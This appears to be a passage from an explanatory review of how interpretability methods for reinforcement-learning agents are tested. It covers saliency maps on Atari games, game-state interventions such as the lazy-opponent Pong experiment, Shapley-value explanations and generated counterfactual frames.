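In the invented Pong example, the values of up, stay and down were 2, 1 and 0, so the advantage of up (its value minus the mean) was 1. Covering the digits lowered all three values by 2 and left the advantage at 1. Covering the ball changed the values to 0, 1 and 0, which lowered the advantage to −⅓. The advantage distinguishes the ball from the digits, but Q(s, a) doesn't, because the value of up fell by 2 in both cases.

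The best method differed between the advantage and the state value, as the methods' formulas suggest. With black fill, SARFA scored highest for the advantage in three of the four games. In Pac-Man it scored 1.70, against 1.23 for occlusion sensitivity and 0.06 for a random map. For the state value, occlusion sensitivity scored highest in Pac-Man and Frostbite, and LIME in the other two games.

In Pac-Man, none of the SARFA maps examined highlighted the score display, while the other methods' maps often did. The score is a good clue to how the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to decide where to move. Both kinds of map could be right about the same agent, but readers need to know which output each one describes.

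Whether a method beat the random maps still depended on the fill. With random fill, the random maps beat all five methods, each at its chosen settings, in Frostbite and Space Invaders. When the researchers gave SARFA blurred circles instead of black ones, it beat the random maps in both games, but its scores on the test with black fill fell. RISE came closest to working in all four versions of the test, but it did considerably worse than a method whose fill and formula suited each version.

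### Both checks on a route planner

Researchers still use randomisation and deletion together. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies both to explanations of a weather model, using randomisation to test an explanation's "sensitivity" to the learned weights and deletion to test its "faithfulness" to the model's behaviour.

In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) combined the two on policies that plan delivery routes. At each step, the policy chooses which of 50 customers the vehicle should visit next. Afifi used gradient methods to find the customer whose data mattered most to the choice, altered that customer's data and recorded how often the choice changed. Afifi repeated the procedure on a copy of the policy with random weights.

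| Network | Choice changed, trained | Choice changed, random weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention network | 47% | 27% | about 1.7 |
| Graph network | 49% | 12% | about 4.2 |
| Graph network with specialised sub-networks | 47% | 14% | about 3.5 |

A ratio near 1 would mean that the procedure works equally well on a network that has learned nothing. All three networks passed, the attention network by the smallest margin. Afifi infers that part of what the attention network's explanations highlight comes from its architecture and not from training. Alternatively, the random copy may have given the customers almost equal probabilities. Altering the top customer's data lowered the log-probability of the copy's choice by only 0.01 on average, compared with 6.18 for the trained network, so many of the copy's changed choices may have been switches between nearly tied customers.

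More worryingly, three gradient methods did almost equally well on the deletion test but produced different explanations. For the attention network, the plain gradient assigned about 60% of the importance to vehicle capacity and customer demand. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, gave the largest share to delivery time windows. A dispatcher asking why the vehicle went to one customer and not another would get two answers, and the checks would not help to choose between them.

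### Agents with a planted hint

A case with a known right answer would easily settle the disagreement. Greydanus and colleagues tried to create one with their hint pixels, which revealed an expert's most probable move. They trained one group of networks to copy the expert with this hint, and a control group with random values in the hint pixels, so the control networks had to use the rest of the screen.

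After three million frames of training, both groups played at or above human level in all three games, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching. The blur maps differed clearly, highlighting the hint pixels for the first group but not for the control group. Greydanus and colleagues say this validates their method, because it found a region they already knew to be important.

The maps also helped people judge which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. Of 31 students who watched videos of the agents, 48% at first chose the one with the hint and 35% chose the control agent. After seeing the maps, 26% chose the agent with the hint and 58% chose the control agent.

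This is better evidence than a randomisation check, because a method that produced noise or outlines would have failed. But the test was easy, because the hint was in a fixed place, apart from everything else, and predicted the right answer almost perfectly. In some frames the map for a network with the hint also highlighted the ball, and the researchers could not tell whether this was an error or the network used both.

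The control group also provides limited evidence about false alarms. Its hint pixels varied at random throughout training, which encouraged the networks to become insensitive to them, even when blurred. A harder case is a feature that an agent ignores but has seen in only a few forms, such as the arrow in the corridor, which the agent ignored while still reacting to the code for "missing". The hint test includes no such feature.

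### Transistors and a transparent console

Testing a method on a system that is already understood can also reveal a mistake in how people interpret a correct measurement. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the Atari console's processor, a chip with 3,510 transistors that engineers understand completely. In a simulation, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

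Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and in some cases stopped only Donkey Kong. A neuroscientist who found such a cell in a brain might be tempted to conclude that it was specific to Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding two binary digits, and none of them is specialised for a game. The experiment measured a real causal effect, since Donkey Kong doesn't start without this transistor. The mistake is to infer the part's role from what fails when it is missing. The experiment doesn't directly test occlusion maps, because it disables an internal component rather than removing an input. But someone could make the same mistake by covering a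 patch of the screen, seeing the agent abandon its tunnel in Breakout, and concluding that the patch is where the agent represents tunnels.

Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on artificial systems like this chip before using them on brains. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) built such a system for testing explanation methods in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*. They wrote two software versions of the whole console, each in a different programming language. On all 64 games they tested, both versions reproduced the contents of memory and every pixel on the screen exactly. The console works in discrete steps, which have no useful gradients, so both versions also supply approximate ones. Researchers can then estimate how a pixel depends on a byte of memory or a movement of the joystick, and compare the result with the console's known wiring.

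In Space Invaders, for example, the joystick moves the player's cannon. A straightforward gradient from the joystick to the screen is 0, because the cannon's position is a whole number and the gradient can't pass through it. A researcher who trusted this gradient would conclude that the joystick doesn't affect the picture. After Maier and colleagues replaced the whole-number step with a smooth approximation, the gradient was nonzero only on the cannon. With a learned network, nobody could have been certain which of the two maps was wrong.

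The console that Maier and colleagues built makes the link from game state to pixels transparent, while an occlusion map is about the link from pixels to action. They say that their gradients explain the machine and not a policy, that they have not yet ranked any explanation methods, and that they have yet to extend the work to learned agents. A test of occlusion maps would also need an agent whose policy is known. The readable decision trees that Delfosse and colleagues trained are one candidate.

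### What the corridor agents would pass

The corridor agents are known in this sense, so we can put them through the checks. All three fit one formula:

P(right) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + v(1 − x₁²))

The weights (w₁, w₂, v) are (4, 0, 0) for agent A, (4, 0, −6) for B and (4, 0, 4) for C. The coin and the arrow are both on the right, and we overwrite each in turn with 0, the code for "missing". To randomise an agent, we replace its weights with the arbitrary values (−1, 2, 1).

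| Agent | Coin's score | Arrow's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0 |
| B | 0.98 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| Any of them, randomised | −0.22 | 0.46 |

Each agent's map changes completely, so all three maps pass. But the three agents rely on the coin equally, and the maps of B and C are badly wrong about how much. The check can't detect this error because it tests only whether a map depends on the weights, and v is a weight just as w₁ is. Since v determines how the agent responds to a code that no corridor produces, a map can pass even if its scores come from inputs unfamiliar to the agent.

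Deletion does worse, because it can give the wrong map a better score. The agent that goes right with probability σ(4x₁ − 8(1 − x₂²)) ignores the arrow in every real corridor, but its behavior changes sharply when the arrow is missing. Its occlusion map gives the arrow 0.96 and the coin 0.48. If we delete the arrow first, following the map's ranking, the probability of going right falls from 0.982 to 0.018 and then to almost 0, for a deletion score of 0.33 (lower is better). If we delete the coin first, the probability falls to 0.5 and then to almost 0, for a score of 0.49, so the map that wrongly ranks the arrow first scores better.

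Reversing the arrow would have exposed the error. With the arrow pointing left and the coin still on the right, this agent goes right with probability 0.982, the same as before.

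## What happens when the game is changed instead of the pixels?

Reversing the arrow exposes the error because it changes the corridor, not just the numbers the agent receives. Researchers can do the same in a video game by changing a variable in the game state and letting the game draw the new frame.

### Letting the game draw the frame

To test whether a Pong agent uses the opponent's paddle, an investigator can change the paddle's vertical position in the console's memory instead of blacking it out. The console then draws the paddle in its new position with its usual colours, and there is no blacked-out patch that might affect the network. In Atrey and colleagues' causal diagram, this intervenes on the game state rather than the pixels and leaves the rendering process intact.

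Changing the game also lets an investigator see whether the agent still wins when it plays to the end, whereas an altered frame yields only one output.

Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games whose variables researchers can set directly. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original games and overwrites the console's memory while they run. Because the source code isn't public, researchers have to work out which memory cells to change. Pong, for example, stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells. Changing one moves the paddle, but changing the other has no effect because the game overwrites it at every step. By 2025, HackAtari offered more than 200 variations on over 30 games.

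HackAtari can't change features that the console doesn't keep in memory, such as the positions of the ladders in the game Kangaroo. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) therefore rewrote more than 45 games from scratch. Researchers have to train new agents for the rewritten games, because small differences from the originals are enough to disrupt agents trained on the originals.

A frame that the game has drawn can still be new to the agent, because ordinary play produces only a tiny fraction of the memory states from which the console can draw a frame. In one variation of Space Invaders, Blüml and colleagues moved the player's shields one pixel to the right, a change that people often miss. A DQN agent's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314. An agent trained with PPO, another common algorithm, did about as well as before.

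Changing the game state therefore avoids the unfamiliarity that a fill introduces, but it can still produce unfamiliar combinations of ordinary things. These are less of a problem, because the result at least shows how the agent would act in a game that someone can run.

### Forty-six claims and three follow-ups

Before running any experiments, Atrey and colleagues surveyed how other researchers used saliency maps. They looked at 90 papers that cited the original descriptions of four kinds of map, and in 11 of them found 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Eight of these claims came from Greydanus and colleagues' work on Atari games. In 40 of the 46, the researchers explained the agent's behaviour as well as saying where it was looking. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

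Sixteen of the claims, including all three follow-ups, were based on maps made by blurring a region or removing an object. The other 30 were based on gradients or attention layers built into the agent.

In one follow-up, researchers who suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route put an extra pellet nearby, and the agent went past without eating it. The same researchers turned a formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down. Their agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Another agent, in the submarine game Seaquest, seemed not to have learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. As a follow-up, its developers ran it several more times and found that it died mainly of suffocation.

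All three follow-ups supported the original claim. The survey is good evidence that researchers rarely checked their claims, but it doesn't show how many unchecked claims were wrong.

Some claims could not have been checked. One paper says that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an experiment that could disprove this. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in a fixed form that names the salient objects, what the agent has learned about them and the resulting behaviour. An investigator can then change the game in a way that tests what the claim predicts. They did this three times, each time with gradient, blur and object maps.

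### A tunnel in a different place

The first claim was the popular one that the bricks in Breakout are salient because the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and steers the ball towards it. If so, the tunnel should stay about equally salient when the whole wall moves sideways, since it is still a tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall by varying distances and measured the average saliency in a box around the tunnel.

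The tunnel became less salient when the wall moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right in this frame, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left. They then mirrored the bricks alone, and finally the bricks, ball and paddle together. The claim predicted that the bright patch would follow the tunnel, but it did not do so in any of these cases. They concluded that the tunnel and the saliency were either both linked to that location or heavily dependent on it.

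This counts against the claim that the agent had a general concept of a tunnel. The agent may still aim at a tunnel in the one place where it usually digs. The experiment can't settle that, because it recorded saliency in the changed games but not where the agent sent the ball. The maps of the changed games were also made with the usual methods, including blurring and painting over objects, so part of the difference could be the agent's reaction to the blur or paint.

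### False scores in Amidar

In Amidar, the player walks along a network of passages and avoids enemies, much as in Pac-Man. The maps highlighted the player's figure, as one would expect, but often highlighted the score display just as strongly. Since the game is deterministic, the agent might have used the score as a guide to how far along its usual route it was. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways:

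- They set it back to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 at the same intervals.
- They froze it at one number between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

They followed the agent for 1,000 steps and averaged the results over 50 samples. The reward fell by differing amounts, usually because the agent died early. The saliency of the display, however, stayed close to its normal course throughout. Across the four alterations, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27 for object maps, and between −0.10 and −0.02 for blur maps. (The paper's text calls all but one of the object-map correlations statistically insignificant, but its own table shows that only one was.)

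The saliency maps alone would not have shown that the agent was playing worse. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency leaves the agent's behaviour "underdetermined", meaning that the same map can accompany very different behaviour.

The experiment does support the maps in one respect, since the agent's play did depend on the digits they highlighted. But the maps could not show how the agent used the digits, and the drop in reward doesn't settle this either. A display that jumps back to 0 mid-game would mislead an agent that navigates by the score, but it might also disrupt an agent that had merely never seen such a jump.

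### Moving the enemies

Enemies in the Amidar maps seemed to Atrey and colleagues to become more salient as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies in order to avoid them. They recorded each enemy's distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved salient enemies nearer or farther away and measured again. The table gives the range of correlations between distance and saliency across the five enemies. A negative correlation means that nearer enemies were more salient.

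| Kind of map | Ordinary play | Enemy moved by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Object removed | −0.30 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Region blurred | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.13 to 0.13 |

They report that distance and saliency were essentially unrelated even in ordinary play, and present the case as a warning about spurious patterns. This is roughly right for the object maps. But for the blur maps, all five correlations were negative and far too large to be due to chance if we treat the frames as independent, so the impression that distance and saliency were related had some basis.

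But the relation mostly disappeared when the researchers set the distance themselves. As in the barometer problem, something else that happens when enemies are near may have raised their saliency. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the second test had fewer samples for four of the five enemies, and moving an enemy changes its position on the board as well as its distance. The researchers also did not test whether the agent avoided enemies, the last part of the claim.

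### How far two games support the conclusion

Atrey and colleagues conclude from these studies that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool", not an explanatory one. In their view, a map is a good source of hypotheses about an agent, but a researcher needs experiments to confirm them.

A few clear failures are enough to show that a plausible reading of a map may be wrong, so two games are enough to support that conclusion.

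These cases aren't enough to estimate how often such readings are wrong. Atrey and colleagues picked hypotheses that seemed "atypical, interesting or popular", and only the tunnel claim was well known from earlier work. They used a single training algorithm, A2C, with default settings, and call the choice of model arbitrary because they were studying methods of explanation, not particular agents. Their agents had no memory, unlike the Breakout agent for which Greydanus and colleagues described a "tunneling mode", so the result casts doubt on that description but doesn't directly refute it.

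The choice of algorithm probably matters. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares agents trained with A2C and three other algorithms on four Atari games, and finds that saliency patterns differ by algorithm. In Breakout, these differences were related to how well the agents coped with changes to the screen. The method adds up the saliency of each object and averages it over a fixed set of 50 inputs, so differences between agents can't come from the frames. Saliency maps may therefore be more informative when averaged than when read one at a time. But the paper acknowledges that saliency alone can't establish what a policy uses, and it also tests the agents' behaviour.

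### The opponent that follows the ball

Pong is the best-studied case in which a sensible-looking map misled people. Delfosse and colleagues had used readable decision trees to show that an agent steered by the opponent's paddle, and they wanted to know whether ordinary deep networks had learned to do the same. The networks could have, because the height of the opponent's paddle almost perfectly predicts the height of the ball.

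Maps of deep agents highlighted the ball and both paddles. We would expect this from a good player, who watches the ball, moves the paddle to meet it and aims past the opponent.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible without changing how it played. The scores of both the deep networks and the decision trees fell to about the level of random play, even though the ball moved as usual and an agent that tracked it should have had little trouble.

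The maps correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle, but the explanation people added was wrong. An agent could produce the same map whether it used the paddle to aim past the opponent or to work out where the ball was.

### Hiding the opponent or stopping it

Making the opponent invisible leaves no patch behind, but it shares a weakness with occlusion because the agent has never seen a rally with only one paddle. A decision tree that receives a list of positions also needs a stand-in value for the missing object, like the 0 in the corridor. The collapse could therefore be a reaction to the unfamiliar input.

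The "lazy enemy" version of Pong avoids this. The opponent returns the ball normally, but then stands still until the agent has hit the ball back. HackAtari does this by holding the opponent's height fixed in memory while the ball flies towards the agent. Every frame still contains a ball and two paddles of the usual shape and colour. Only the relation between the ball and the opponent changes, just as reversing the arrow changes only its relation to the coin.

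Blüml and colleagues tested many kinds of agent on this version, all trained only on the original game. DQN, M-DQN, i-DQN and C51 learn to estimate the value of each action, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly. Two more PPO agents received masks that show the objects without the background. The score is points won minus points lost, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

| Player | Original Pong | Lazy opponent |
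|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO with object masks | 18 | 12 |
| PPO with binary masks | 19 | 12 |
| Human novices | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

Five of the six agents that play from ordinary frames went from winning to losing heavily. They still did somewhat better than random play, which would fit an agent that lines up with the opponent. Such an agent would wait at the height where the opponent last hit the ball and return only balls that arrived near there.

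IMPALA lost so little that its two scores are within each other's margin of error. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its training procedure may be the reason, but it also started from a much lower score, and a single comparison can't show which difference matters. The agents with masks lost six or seven points and kept winning, although the opponent was as visible to them as the ball. Perhaps the masks made the small ball easier to follow, so the opponent was less useful as a guide. Many Pong agents rely on the opponent, to an extent that depends on how they learn and what they observe, but it is too broad to say that Pong agents do so in general.

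### A harder game, a fragile agent or the wrong cue?

Blüml and colleagues caution that a drop in score doesn't prove that an agent learned the wrong thing, because it could come from "bad adaptation capabilities". An agent might rely on the right things in Pong and still fail when the game changes. A drop could also mean that the new version is harder.

The study focused on changes that should make a game easier, to exclude harder games, and tested 128 people on 15 of the changed games. Average scores rose in 13 of them. The evidence is weak for Pong, where the novices' improvement was within the margin of error and everyone played the changed version last, after about half an hour of practice. They also lost badly in both versions, so we can infer little from their scores about how the change would affect a strong player.

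Training new agents on the changed game makes the cause of failure clearer. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues report that PPO agents trained on the original Pong scored 16.0 on that version and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. PPO agents trained against the lazy opponent from the start scored 18.1. The changed game is evidently no harder to master, so the first group failed because of the policy it had learned.

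This leaves open whether that policy followed the opponent or was simply fragile, and there is plenty of evidence of fragility. When Blüml and colleagues coloured the ball and the player's paddle red in Breakout, PPO's score fell from 391 to 4. Breakout has no opponent to follow, and the change affected only appearance. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse and colleagues tested PPO agents on changed versions of 15 games, and the agents mostly did worse and only rarely better. The collapse against the lazy opponent could be another example of this fragility.

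The comparison that comes closest to separating the two uses agents that never observe the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects their decision-tree agents receive, along with some other features they judged unnecessary, and retrained the agents. These agents scored 17.5 on ordinary Pong, against 17.2 for agents with the full list, so an agent can play well without seeing the opponent. They could also play when the opponent was invisible, whereas the performance of the agents with the full list collapsed.

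The agents whose input left out the opponent were, in a sense, guaranteed to succeed when it was invisible, because hiding it did not change their input. That makes them a good control. Both groups faced the same ball and opponent, and only agents that had learned with the opponent among their inputs failed. For the decision trees, we can read the rule that caused the failure, but for the deep networks we have to infer the cause from the similar pattern of scores.

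A more direct test would record where the agent goes as well as how often it fails. In the corridor, one agent follows the arrow, σ(4x₂), and another goes left whenever coin and arrow disagree, σ(4x₁ − 4(1 − x₁x₂)). With the coin on the right and the arrow pointing left, both go right with probability 0.018, so they fail equally often. With the coin on the left and the arrow pointing right, the first goes right with probability 0.982 and the second almost never does, so only the first agent's direction changes with the arrow across these two cases.

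In Pong, an investigator could keep the ball in one place and put the opponent above it in some trials and below it in others. If the agent's paddle moved towards the opponent's height each time, the agent would be using the opponent as a guide. If the paddle made the same error wherever the opponent was, the unusual scene would be the more likely cause.

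## Can the removed part be replaced with something realistic?

The Pong experiments worked because researchers could overwrite the opponent's height in the console's memory. A robot that acts on camera images has no such memory to edit, and even in Atari games some features can't be edited this way. In these cases, an investigator can train a second network on ordinary observations to generate new ones that look real.

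Researchers use such networks in two ways. Some hide part of the observation and fill the gap with plausible content to test whether the agent needed the hidden information. Others generate a whole new frame, as close to the original as possible, on which the agent would choose a different action. This frame depicts a counterfactual state.

### Filling the gap from its surroundings

To explain an image classifier, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, average its answer over everything that could plausibly have been in the hidden region r:

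p(c | x outside r) = E[ p(c | x outside r, x̂ᵣ) ], with x̂ᵣ drawn from p(xᵣ | x outside r)

Here x is the photograph, c is the label and x̂ᵣ is the new content. This is a conditional fill. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so a generative network has to supply the samples. The strongest network they used is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make pictures that another network, the discriminator, can't tell from real ones.

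Their method, FIDO, also searches for the region, so nobody has to slide a patch across the picture. Each pixel has a probability of being kept, which starts at 0.5. In each round, the program draws random masks from these probabilities, fills the dropped pixels, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities. The search can have either of two goals:

- For the *smallest deletion region*, minimise E[s + λ × pixels replaced].
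- For the *smallest supporting region*, minimise E[−s + λ × pixels kept].

The score s = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of the original label, and λ sets the price of each pixel. (The paper's printed formulas swap the two penalties, which contradicts its own definition of the mask.)

The deletion goal is to find the region whose replacement most changes the decision. It gave maps with more stray marks. Chang and colleagues suspect that the goal is too easy to meet, because raising the probability of any of ImageNet's 999 other labels is enough. They therefore used the supporting goal for the rest of their experiments, so their main results show which small region is enough to preserve the label, but not what happens when that region is removed.

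They compared six fills on 50,000 photographs using two measures, both of which are better when lower. For the Saliency Metric, a program draws the smallest box around the important pixels, enlarges the contents and runs the classifier on them. The score is low if the box is small and the classifier is still confident. Localisation error is the share of photographs in which this box doesn't match the one people drew around the object.

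| Fill | Saliency Metric | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colours | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Simpler generative network | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| GAN | −0.021 | 57.0% |

The GAN was best on one measure and worst on the other. Drawing a box in the centre of every photograph, regardless of its content, gave an error of only 46.9%. Chang and colleagues reply that a map of what a classifier uses needn't match the outline of an object. In a photograph of a fish in a net, for example, FIDO highlighted part of the net, which may well have helped the classifier.

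The Saliency Metric is good evidence that the small regions are enough for the classifier, since the enlarged crop contains no generated pixels. In another test, the researchers removed pixels in order of importance and filled the holes with the same GAN. FIDO with the GAN did best there too, but it had an advantage because the test used the same fill as its map. Sharing a fill also distorted the insertion scores of Atari maps. The researchers acknowledge the advantage, and point out that maps made with the other two context-based fills also beat those made with blurs or with fixed or random colours.

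### Averaging over states that the agent visits

When an agent receives a short list of features instead of pixels, an investigator can take the replacements from the agent's own experience instead of using a generator. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek describe one such method, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which extends their 2023 conference paper.

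Suppose the agent is in state s and we reveal only the features in a set C. SVERL takes all the states the agent visits in which those features have the same values, and averages the policy over them:

π̃(C) = E[π(S, a) | S_C = s_C] = Σ p(s′ | s_C) π(s′, a), summed over all states s′

The weight p(s′ | s_C) is the probability that an agent following its policy is in s′, given the revealed features. The weighted average π̃(C) is used as v(C) in the Shapley formula. Beechey and colleagues prove that, of all policies that use only the features in C, this average is closest to the original policy in mean squared error.

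They considered using a placeholder for the missing features but rejected it, because an agent that never trained with the placeholder has not learned to treat it as a sign that something is missing. The 0 in the corridor has the same problem. SVERL never runs an agent on a 0, so it correctly gives agents A, B and C the same scores. The researchers also rejected training a new agent on fewer features, because it would be solving a different problem and might act quite differently.

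Their main example is a self-driving car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and gives the distance as 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives it as 2 miles. The car turns right, then left, and arrives. The table shows the probability of turning right at the first junction.

| Revealed features | P(right) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| Direction only | 1 |
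| Distance only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

Whichever feature comes first raises the probability by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so direction and distance get 0.25 each. Yet the paper describes the car as following the direction and not using the distance. The distance gets credit for the same reason as the unused arrow in the corridor. Only one of the two junctions is 10 miles away, so the direction can be inferred from the distance. If the car instead chose at random whenever it couldn't see the arrow, a variant the paper also works out, direction would get 0.5 and distance 0.

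Beechey and colleagues present the equal split as the right result for equally informative features. They mainly use the conditional fill, to avoid impossible states, and they warn that their scores "do not reveal causal mechanisms". In this example, though, someone could easily create the missing combination by putting up a sign that points left and says 10 miles, and then see which way the car turns.

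SVERL's scores can't be averaged into a general ranking either. The distance adds 0.25 to the probability of turning right at the first junction and subtracts 0.25 at the second, so its average score is 0. The paper proves that every feature's score averages to 0 over the states the agent visits, whatever the policy.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

SVERL keeps apart three things that a feature can influence:

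- *Behaviour* is the probability of an action, as in the table above.
- An *outcome* is the reward the agent goes on to collect if it has only the features in C whenever it is in this state and all of them everywhere else.
- A *prediction* is someone's estimate of that reward, which may be the agent's own value estimate.

The car shows how they differ. It loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for arriving. At the first junction, both roads lead to the destination and are equally long, so the car collects 8 points whichever way it turns. The sign therefore affects its behaviour but not the outcome. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. Without the sign, it would turn at random and collect 4 points on average, compared with 9 with it. Direction and distance each account for 2.5 points of the difference.

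For predictions, the baseline is 8.5, the average of the values at the two junctions. At the first junction the true value is 8, so direction and distance get −0.25 each. These scores are negative because the sign shows that the car is still far from its destination, not because the sign makes the car do worse.

The outcome and prediction scores differ even more in a game of noughts and crosses. The agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and every state has a value of 0. In one position, the opponent threatens to complete a line and the agent has to block. The opponent's two marks get the highest outcome scores, because the agent might lose if it couldn't see them. All nine squares get a prediction score of 0, because knowing what is in a square doesn't help predict a result that never varies.

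Beechey and colleagues point out that several earlier projects applied SHAP to an agent's value function. Like occlusion maps of the value estimate, the resulting scores explain a prediction of future reward and may show nothing about how the agent chooses its moves.

### From 53 states to 280 billion

Exact SVERL scores require summing over all states and all sets of features, and 36 features give about 69 billion sets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces these sums with two trained networks.

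One network receives a state with some features hidden by an impossible value and learns to predict what the agent would do in the complete state. Many complete states share the same visible features, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the agent's average output across those states, which is π̃(C). The impossible value causes no problem because this network trains with it and the agent never receives it. The other network learns to output the Shapley values directly.

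Beechey and Şimşek checked the networks on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, where they could compute the exact answers. The mean squared errors fell below 0.01. Errors in the first network carried over to the second, which was less accurate when it learned from the first network's approximations than from exact averages. Skipping the first network and drawing one matching state at random for each update avoided this and halved the training time.

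They then trained on versions of the game with 24 to 36 features, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states. The number of updates hardly grew with the size of the game. But nobody can compute the exact answers for a game that large, so although the stable training loss shows that the networks had finished learning, it doesn't show whether their scores are right.

Pixels are harder still to replace realistically, because the formula has to average over several visited states that agree on the revealed features. If those features are thousands of pixels from an Atari frame, only one recorded frame may match, and the average is then just the agent's original output. Beechey and Şimşek say that continuous states raise a similar problem, because an agent's recorded experience covers them too sparsely, and suggest training a network to model the distribution.

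*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses an image network to compress each stack of Atari frames into 16 numbers, then applies SVERL's average to those numbers instead of the pixels. It also trains simple models, such as decision trees, to copy the agent. In Ms. Pac-Man, the trees that copied two of the three agents scored almost exactly as much as the originals. In Road Runner, the corresponding trees earned 98.9% and 102.7% of the originals' reward.

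These figures are little help in judging the Shapley scores, because the trees learn from the agent's actions and don't use the scores. The third Ms. Pac-Man agent is more informative. It took the same action in every state, so its choice didn't depend on the state, and its scores were close to 0, as they should be.

Compression also makes the scores hard to interpret. A rule in one of the trees tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but the feature has no name and may combine a ghost, a wall and the player. Someone who wants to know whether the agent relies on the ghost would still have to find out what feature 13 responds to.

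### Drawing a frame that changes the agent's mind

With a counterfactual state, nobody has to decide what to hide. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, built a system that redraws an Atari frame so that the agent should prefer another action. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder compresses the frame into 16 numbers. A discriminator tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from these numbers, and the encoder learns to make that impossible. The 16 numbers end up describing the scene without the details that inform the action.
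2. A generator learns to redraw the frame from the 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. It has to use the probabilities, because the encoder has left out the information they carry.
3. To explain a decision, the program gives the generator the same 16 numbers with new probabilities that favour a different action. The generator draws a frame to match.

Setting the new action's probability to 1 could produce poor pictures, because the agent may never be that certain. The program instead starts from the agent's own internal state, compressed to a point z₀, and looks for a nearby point z that minimises

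‖z − z₀‖² + ln(1 − P(a′ | z))

where P(a′ | z) is the probability of the new action a′. The first term keeps z close to z₀, and the second falls as the new action becomes more likely. The probabilities at the best z go to the generator.

In one Space Invaders frame, the agent moves left and shoots. In the redrawn frame, one enemy is missing, and the agent is supposed to move right. A viewer can infer that the agent was targeting that enemy.

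Olson and colleagues first asked thirty people to rate frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, redrawn frames 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down version of the system 1.93. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the real and redrawn frames, but the averages are almost a point apart, and the researchers don't claim that the redrawn frames are perfect.

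They then tested whether the frames help people find a fault. They trained two Space Invaders agents with similar scores, one of which couldn't see its own ship. Sixty people watched both agents play and guessed which was faulty. Half then saw redrawn frames, and the other half saw the nearest real frames, out of 25 million, on which the agent had acted differently.

| Explanation | Found the faulty agent, before | After | Also named the fault, after |
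|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn frames | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest real frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Redrawn frames helped a great deal because they never moved the faulty agent's ship. The fall from 63% to 47% could be due to chance, but the real frames clearly didn't help much. They often differed from the original in many ways at once, and some even came from a new round of the game, so people couldn't tell which differences mattered. A realistic frame is of little use as an explanation unless it is also close to the original.

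Participants in the study had to find something that an agent couldn't see at all, which is the easiest case. An agent that sees the ball and the opponent but follows the wrong one would be much harder to diagnose.

### How often does the agent really act differently?

Olson and colleagues train a generator to draw frames that correspond to given action probabilities, but they don't check during training whether the agent picks the intended action when shown the finished frame. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (*GANterfactual-RL*, 2023) measured how often it does and proposed a simpler method.

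Their idea comes from programs that turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra and leave the background alone. They record frames from the agent's play and sort them by the action the agent chose, so that all the "left" frames form one category and all the "right" frames another. A GAN then learns to convert frames from any category to any other. Its generator has to meet three demands:

- The discriminator should take the new frame for a real one.
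- The discriminator, which also learns to guess the agent's action from a frame, should assign the new frame to the intended action.
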